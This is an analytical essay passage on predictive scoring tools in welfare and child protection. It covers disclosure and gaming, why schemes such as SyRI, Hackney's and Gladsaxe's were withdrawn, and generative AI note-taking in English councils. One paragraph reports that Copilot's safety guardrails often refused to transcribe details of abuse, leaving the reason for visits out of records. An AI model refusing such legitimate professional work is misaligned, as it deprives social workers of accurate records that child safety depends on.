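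Performance figures need to come from live use. If DWP had published an entry for its Housing Benefit model in 2020, it could have quoted the pilot's success rate, which was far better than the rate Big Brother Watch later uncovered. A field for the previous year's results, with the date and number of cases, would have revealed the gap without a campaign. So would a field for random checks on unflagged cases. An authority that had to leave that field empty would be admitting that it did not know what its model missed.

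### Would disclosure help fraudsters?

Authorities that refuse to release details of fraud models usually argue that fraudsters would use the details to avoid being flagged. DWP makes this argument about the national benefits system, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP accused of shielding AI deployments from public scrutiny*. The Dutch state made the same argument about SyRI.

Amnesty International replies that many models use characteristics such as race or disability, which people cannot change in order to cheat. That is correct, so a department has little reason to hide whether its model uses nationality. But a claimant can lie about a partner, savings or hours of work, and would benefit from knowing which lie lowers the score most.

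Whether the argument holds depends on what the authority would disclose.

| Information | Use to a cheat | Use to everybody else |
|---|---|---|
| That a score prompted this check | Little, because the check has already begun | Claimants can ask for reasons |
| The records about this person that raised the score | Some, if the person plans to claim again | Claimants can correct an old address or another person's debt |
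| List of variables | Some, as a hint about which answers matter | Outsiders can spot stand-ins for origin or disability |
| Exact weights and threshold | Considerable | Experts can test how the model treats different people |
| Error rates, overall and by group | Almost none | The public can judge whether the model works, and for whom |

The argument is strongest for the weights and threshold of a model in use, but even there it is weaker when the authority can easily verify an answer. Someone who understates wages to get a lower score will be caught if the tax office sends the council the true figure. Random checks also help, but their effect is limited. If an office checks 5% of unflagged claims each year, a cheat who has learned how to avoid a flag has about a 77% chance of escaping a random check for five years.

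The argument that disclosure would help fraudsters fails almost completely for error rates. It is difficult to see how a fraudster could exploit knowing that a model wrongly flags one nationality more often than another. Big Brother Watch obtained internal documents showing statistically significant biases in a DWP model that scores almost a million requests for benefit advances each year. Analyses of that model and other pilot tools found disparities by age, nationality, relationship status and reported illness. DWP responded to criticism by saying that it has appropriate safeguards and that staff make all decisions about entitlement and payment after looking at the available evidence. Publishing the error rates would let people judge how well those safeguards work.

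The risk of gaming also falls once a model is no longer used, so authorities have little excuse for withholding old ones. While a model is in use, an authority can show the sensitive parts in confidence to an auditor or a judge. The Dutch state, fearing that disclosure would help fraudsters, gave the judges in The Hague too little information to check even its basic claims about SyRI, although the judges had no reason to game the system.

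## Why schemes were withdrawn and what followed

A Dutch court ended SyRI in February 2020 because it was unlawful. The government could have appealed, but Tamara van Ark, the junior minister responsible, decided not to because SyRI was neither efficient nor effective, according to Redden and colleagues. Media reports suggested that it had found only cases that officials already knew about.

### Four ways a scheme can end

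People use "abandoned" for at least four different situations.

| Reason for withdrawal | Example | Evidence about accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The tool did not work well enough | Hackney's system for profiling families | Some, depending on what the council tested |
| A court, politicians or the public found it unlawful or unacceptable | Gladsaxe's model for finding vulnerable children | Usually little |
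| Circumstances changed | North Tyneside's benefit checks, partly because claims fell | Little |
| The supplier ended the service | Gedling's benefit checks | None |

Cases often fit more than one row. The child welfare agency in Illinois adopted Rapid Safety Feedback in 2015, when child deaths were rising. The tool gave every child named in an abuse allegation a score from 1 to 100. Redden and colleagues report that it gave 369 children under nine a "100 percent chance of death or serious injury" within two years. It also failed to predict two child deaths that caused public controversy. The agency's new director, Beverly Walker, did not renew the contract in December 2017, and complained that the tool was not predicting "any of the bad cases". Investigators had also found that the agency mishandled the contract, which it awarded without competition.

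The two deaths are weak evidence against the tool, since even a good tool misses some cases. The 369 scores are stronger evidence, because they could be right only if every one of those children died or was seriously injured. The supplier later said it regretted the wording. The agency's records also had data-entry errors and missing links between siblings, so the same method might have done better elsewhere.

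New Zealand stopped its model for a different reason. Researchers at the University of Auckland had designed it to identify young children at risk of abuse so that the government could offer their families help. In 2015 the social development minister, Anne Tolley, halted the work before a planned observational study. More than half of the families the model picked out would have been false positives. Neil Ballantyne, who studied the episode, calls the ending a political decision. Rhema Vaithianathan, who had worked on the model, later led the team behind Allegheny County's tool. A randomised trial of a similar tool in Colorado found signs that it reduced harm to children. Tolley may still have been right to stop the work, since scoring families is more intrusive when nobody has reported them.

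A council's decision to keep or cancel a tool therefore doesn't prove whether the tool works. Suppose 100 councils buy scoring tools and half of the tools improve decisions. Over five years, councils drop 30 of the 50 useless tools, but also 20 of the 50 useful ones because budgets shrink, laws change or suppliers leave. Then 40% of the cancelled tools were useful, and 40% of the tools still running are useless. These numbers are invented, but in a real case, Rotterdam used its model for four years although it was only 50% better than chance.

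### Sixty-one cancelled systems

The largest collection of cancellations comes from a study by Redden and colleagues at Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab. Between February and September 2020, they asked researchers and campaigners for examples and searched news reports, government documents and other websites. They found 61 systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. They then examined 12 cases closely and interviewed 23 people.

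| Factor in the decision | Systems |
|---|---:|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical official review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Supplier withdrew the system | 3 |
| Other | 5 |

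The figures add up to 147 because most systems had several factors, about 2.4 on average. Nine of the 19 cases counted as "legal action" were political decisions by city councils to ban facial recognition or predictive policing, rather than lawsuits.

Governments stopped 31 of the systems after putting them into use, nine after a pilot and three during development. (The 31 is a separate count from the 31 systems whose effectiveness they doubted.) The remaining 18 were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, mostly on facial recognition, so there may have been no system to cancel. Governments had therefore put 72% of the other 43 systems into use before stopping them. That share is worrying because it suggests that the serious checks usually came after people had been exposed to the tool.

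The study is a weaker guide to welfare and child protection than its size suggests. Thirty-two of the systems were in policing and law, 12 in welfare and five in child protection. More than half were in North America. The fieldwork also predates Rotterdam's pause in 2021 and the decisions in Bristol and Amsterdam in 2023.

These cases can't be used to calculate a cancellation rate, because nobody knows how many systems governments were using. Asking campaigners for examples probably also produced more cases that had involved campaigns, and a council that quietly let a licence expire would be easy to miss. Public explanations may be incomplete too, since it is easier for a council to announce that a system didn't deliver the benefits than that the council was about to be sued. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) examined 40 campaigns against algorithms, 24 of which had ended with the algorithm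 being abandoned in at least one place, and speculated that organisations had unstated motives such as financial projections.

### Hackney's Early Help Profiling System

Hackney began paying Xantura in 2015. The company's system was originally meant to flag the 20 highest-risk families that social workers were not already working with, and to summarise the reasons. The data covered earlier referrals to social care, school exclusions, truancy, youth offending, domestic abuse and antisocial behaviour, according to Hackney Citizen's *Town Hall drops pilot programme profiling families without their knowledge*. Steve Liddicott, the council's head of service for children, told Community Care that the system also looked at debt, unemployment and housing. The council removed names before sending the data to Xantura, which returned the cases sorted by priority.

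The council did not tell families that it was using their data in this way. In 2015 it argued that telling them could prejudice the process. Hackney Citizen's *Hackney Council pays £360k to data firm whose software profiles troubled families* reported that in October 2018 the council also refused to reveal which indicators the system used, because Xantura considered them commercially sensitive. Xantura dropped its objection that December. Until then, a parent whose file wrongly recorded antisocial behaviour had no way of knowing that the system used this information.

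Accounts conflict on whether alerts led to action during the trial. In early 2018 Community Care reported that alerts had already triggered early interventions. That October the council said that alerts prompted no action, because the system was only running alongside its usual work. If the council was right, the trial did families little direct harm, but it could not show whether acting on an alert would have helped anyone.

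The system had flagged 350 families by September 2018, and Apolitical, a policy network, said that 80% of its alerts were valid. The local Liberal Democrats then used freedom of information requests to ask how many children the system had found who would benefit from early help and were not already known to the council, and the answer was seven. These figures can all be true, because an alert can be correct about a family that social workers already know well. Even a tool with high precision is of little use if it flags families that staff could have identified themselves.

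The council paid Xantura £361,400 over four years, including £91,400 from an innovation programme run by London Councils, which represents the capital's boroughs. That is about £51,600 for each of the seven children. Liddicott had pointed out that a year in care costs around £50,000, so the system would have had to prevent a little over seven years of care in total to recover this spending, which it could not do through alerts that led to no action.

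In October 2019 the council said it had not achieved the expected benefits. The data were more limited than it had hoped and varied in quality, so the results were not useful enough to justify more spending. Xantura's chief executive, Wajid Shafiq, told The Guardian that the company had "never been unable to develop a reliable predictive model" and that irregular updates of the source data were a bigger issue. Both explanations can be true, but a model that needs better records than the council has will not work for that council.

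### Gladsaxe and the points that caused a scandal

Gladsaxe, a Danish municipality of about 70,000 people near Copenhagen, never reached the trial stage. Kristensen (2022), in *Hvorfor Gladsaxemodellen fejlede* ("Why the Gladsaxe model failed"), reconstructed the project from internal documents and 13 interviews with politicians, managers and staff. The project began when staff noticed in 2016 that they often first identified struggling children between the ages of 8 and 12, although different departments had each seen signs earlier.

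The Danish municipality of Gladsaxe wanted to combine 44 possible warning signs for families with children up to six. The signs included unemployment, divorce, a parent's mental illness and missed medical appointments. Danish law did not permit this use of records, so Gladsaxe applied for an exemption under a scheme that let selected municipalities experiment. The town council approved the application by 24 votes to one. The ministry refused it in December 2017, but said it would try to permit such projects through a general change in the law.

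In March 2018 the Danish government cited Gladsaxe's idea in a plan to eliminate what it called "ghettos". The newspaper Politiken reported that the government wanted to monitor all families with children and give them points. The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, repeats the reported values: 3,000 points for mental illness, 1,000 for missing a doctor's appointment, 500 for unemployment and 300 for missing the dentist. Danes responded with outrage and jokes about forgotten dental check-ups, and critics compared the project to Orwell's *1984*, East Germany and China.

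According to Kristensen, the points were a misunderstanding. The planned model was a decision tree, which sorts families into groups using a series of questions and estimates the percentage at risk in each group. Staff would then have reviewed the result and either deleted it or asked the family for consent to go further. If the family refused, staff would have deleted the case.

Kristensen's account relies on people who had reason to defend the project, and the municipality's director for children said that the model changed during development, so an early version might have used points. Whether it used points or a decision tree matters less than the project's defenders think. The main objection was to combining private records about every family without asking for consent until after the scoring, and a decision tree would have done that too. But the defenders made a serious argument that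 a municipality also makes an ethical choice when it holds the signs of a child's distress and doesn't put them together.

The new data protection law passed in May 2018 without the permission Gladsaxe needed. By autumn, managers were giving priority to projects that did not use algorithms. On 3 December thieves stole four computers from the town hall, including one that held a spreadsheet with about 20,000 people's national identity numbers. The theft badly damaged trust in the municipality, although it had nothing to do with the model. Eleven days later a party in the governing coalition withdrew its support, and in January 2019 Gladsaxe shelved the project.

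The project's end shows how weak its political support was. Councillors had voted for it almost unanimously, but several told Kristensen that they had not understood it well enough to defend it when it was criticised. Its end is not evidence of how well the model would have predicted, because the model was never finished.

### Sunderland, Thurrock and Bristol

Sunderland's contract with Palantir expired. The council told The Guardian that it had always intended not to renew it, and that Palantir had trained council staff to manage without the company. The hub had helped to find people at risk of sexual exploitation and areas at risk of flooding, among other uses. There was no review, so the contract's end does not show whether the hub was worth the money.

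Thurrock, in Essex, piloted Xantura's model around the same time as Hackney, using similar indicators such as truancy and domestic abuse. Hackney's disappointing pilot is a reason to ask whether Thurrock's data were equally poor, but it doesn't prove that they were.

Bristol shut down both of its exploitation models in May 2023. Its outside reviewers saw more value in the joined records than in the scores, so a council in that position is probably best off dropping the scores and keeping the records.

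### What replaced the scores

Hackney did not need a replacement, because its social workers had carried on as before. Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose own bias it had already measured. After SyRI ended, the Dutch government said it would look into better technology for detecting fraud.

The most encouraging example is Gladsaxe, where, after the model was withdrawn, four family support workers approached parents of the kind it was supposed to find and offered short, intensive help without opening a social work case. The director for children said that several hundred families had taken part and that none had refused. The director is an interested party, but there is also an outside evaluation. *Helhedsindsats for udsatte familier* (Hjelmar, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2020) studied a whole-family programme that Gladsaxe ran from 2016 to 2019, and Kristensen describes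 the results as very good. Because that programme started before the model was withdrawn, the evaluation supports this kind of help but does not show whether the model would have found more families who needed it.

There are few other measurements of what happens after a withdrawal. A council could learn a lot by first switching off the score for a randomly chosen half of its teams and comparing how many families each half missed. This would cost very little, but a council that has just announced the end of an embarrassing project has little wish to study it further.

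### English children's services in 2026

The AI used in English children's services is now mostly generative rather than predictive. The Local Government Association's *State of the sector* (2025) defines predictive AI as AI that tries to predict an outcome for an individual, and generative AI as AI that produces text or images. Generative AI has spread very quickly. The Local Government Association's *Data and digital maturity in children's social care* (2026) reports a survey from November and December 2025 that 110 of 151 authorities answered. Children's services were using AI in 79% of the authorities that responded. Among those, 95% used Microsoft Copilot, a general assistant that comes with office software, and 53% used Magic Notes, a social work tool that councils have to buy separately.

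Only 4% of the authorities that replied had an AI strategy specifically for children's services, but another 38% had a strategy for the whole authority and 74% had guidance for staff. 46% were using or considering these tools while their strategy was unfinished. These figures may slightly overstate how prepared authorities were overall, since those that did not reply were about twice as likely to have a "requires improvement" rating from inspectors.

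The same survey suggests that Hackney's problem persists. Half of the authorities said that poor data quality hindered sharing between their own services. A child's NHS number helps staff match records from different agencies, but only 28% of authorities collected it in all early help cases, compared with 79% in child protection and care cases. Supporters of prediction most want to use it in early help, where records are hardest to join. Only a third of authorities had data staff who regularly used statistical analysis, so most would struggle to check a supplier's model themselves.

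Some councils still use predictive analytics. *AI in local government* (2026) reviewed 101 case studies and found that the most common uses of AI were note-taking, transcription and translation. Predictive analytics was among the other uses. The example it gives is forecasting the need for services, which can mean estimating next year's demand for foster homes and need not involve scoring individual families.

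The government has neither banned predictive AI in children's social care nor told councils to adopt it. It has mainly been asking questions. In *AI & technology in children's social care* (2026), a call for evidence that ran from March to May, the Department for Education acknowledged having "limited information" on how councils used these tools in practice. The definition of AI it adopted includes predictions, but the examples it named were transcription tools, assistants and chatbots. It asked councils how they had assessed risks beforehand and whether they had consulted staff or citizens.

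The department also paid for discussion groups with hundreds of social workers, managers and data staff between June and October. Social Finance's *Facilitating the national conversation on AI in children's social care* (2026) reports a strong consensus that professional judgement must stay central, and describes keeping a "human in the loop" as a red line. Participants also said that councils needed to rethink their quality checks, which is the more useful point because almost every scheme in this history officially had a human in the loop.

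Critics want the government to be more careful about prediction in particular. *Predictive AI in children's social care* (2026), published by the family law barristers' chambers 4PB, summarises an article by Baljinder Bath, who accepts that predictive AI could do good but warns that careless use could harm marginalised groups. *The (problematic) rise of predictive analytics in children's social care* describes time savings from data solutions as an assumption that councils made under financial pressure. Both criticisms are fair, but England's caution also has a drawback. England is still gathering opinions while the American federal child welfare agency is paying ten jurisdictions to pilot predictive models. If those pilots include good trials, the United States will find out what works first.

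### Mistakes in notes and summaries

A language model that writes up a home visit can leave out something important or add something nobody said. There is little evidence on how often this happens. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 39 social workers in 17 councils. *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) reports that many said the tools saved time, but that their views varied widely on how accurate the tools were and who was responsible for checking them.

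NIHR's *AI Youth Council*, a page from Britain's public funder of health and care research, includes an alarming example that one social worker gave the institute. Copilot often would not transcribe details of abuse because of its safety guardrails, which stop a general assistant from producing disturbing material. These rules make sense for most office workers, but in child protection they can leave the reason for a visit out of the transcript. One person's experience doesn't establish an error rate, but the fault is systematic, so it would tend to recur in the most serious cases. The same page describes a social worker with dyslexia who uses one tool to transcribe a conversation and another to summarise the transcript. This helps, but the second tool cannot restore anything the first one dropped.

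Oversight is more likely to work here than it was with benefit scores, because a social worker who was in the room has information the tool lacks, can see all of its output, and is free to change it. But a manager who opens the file six months later, or a colleague who takes over the case, has only the text. Suppose a council's staff produce 1,000 notes a month with these tools, 2% of the notes omit something important, and social workers catch three-quarters of the omissions. Five faulty notes a month, or 60 a year, would still enter the files, where they would look as complete as the rest.

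Several of the older failures could easily happen again. The institute's researchers found that councils' evaluations put efficiency ahead of what happened to people. Bristol, similarly, could count the cases it had allocated but could not say whether the scores had improved decisions. Time saved is easy to measure, but to measure accuracy a council would have to compare a random sample of notes with the recordings. It would need to count what the notes left out as well as what they made up, because reading the notes alone would reveal almost none of the omissions.

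Managers could also overestimate the time a tool saves by ignoring the time needed to check its output. If a note that took an hour to write now takes 10 minutes to generate and 20 to check, the tool saves half an hour. A manager who assumes it saves 50 minutes and assigns extra cases on that basis leaves no time for checking.

Families would be well placed to notice mistakes in their records, as they would have been in Hackney, but few can easily see them. In the Local Government Association's July survey, only 5% of authorities had technology that let parents view their children's records, and 4% had it for children themselves. Bias is even harder to spot by looking at one family or one caseload. *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work education*, from the regulator Social Work England, warns that bias in commercial models may reinforce inequity and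 says that awareness of this is low. If a tool described mothers' drinking more harshly than fathers', each note might seem fine on its own, and only someone comparing hundreds of them would see the difference.

The notes may also be used to train future risk models. Changes in writing habits may explain why adding social workers' reports did not reliably improve the models that researchers tested in four English councils. Magic Notes alone is now used by about four in ten of the authorities that answered the survey, a larger change in writing habits than any those researchers faced. A model trained on older notes could treat the software's phrasing as a sign that families had changed, and one trained on newer notes would miss whatever the software left out. Councils that may try prediction again should at least record which notes a language model drafted and keep the social worker's corrections.
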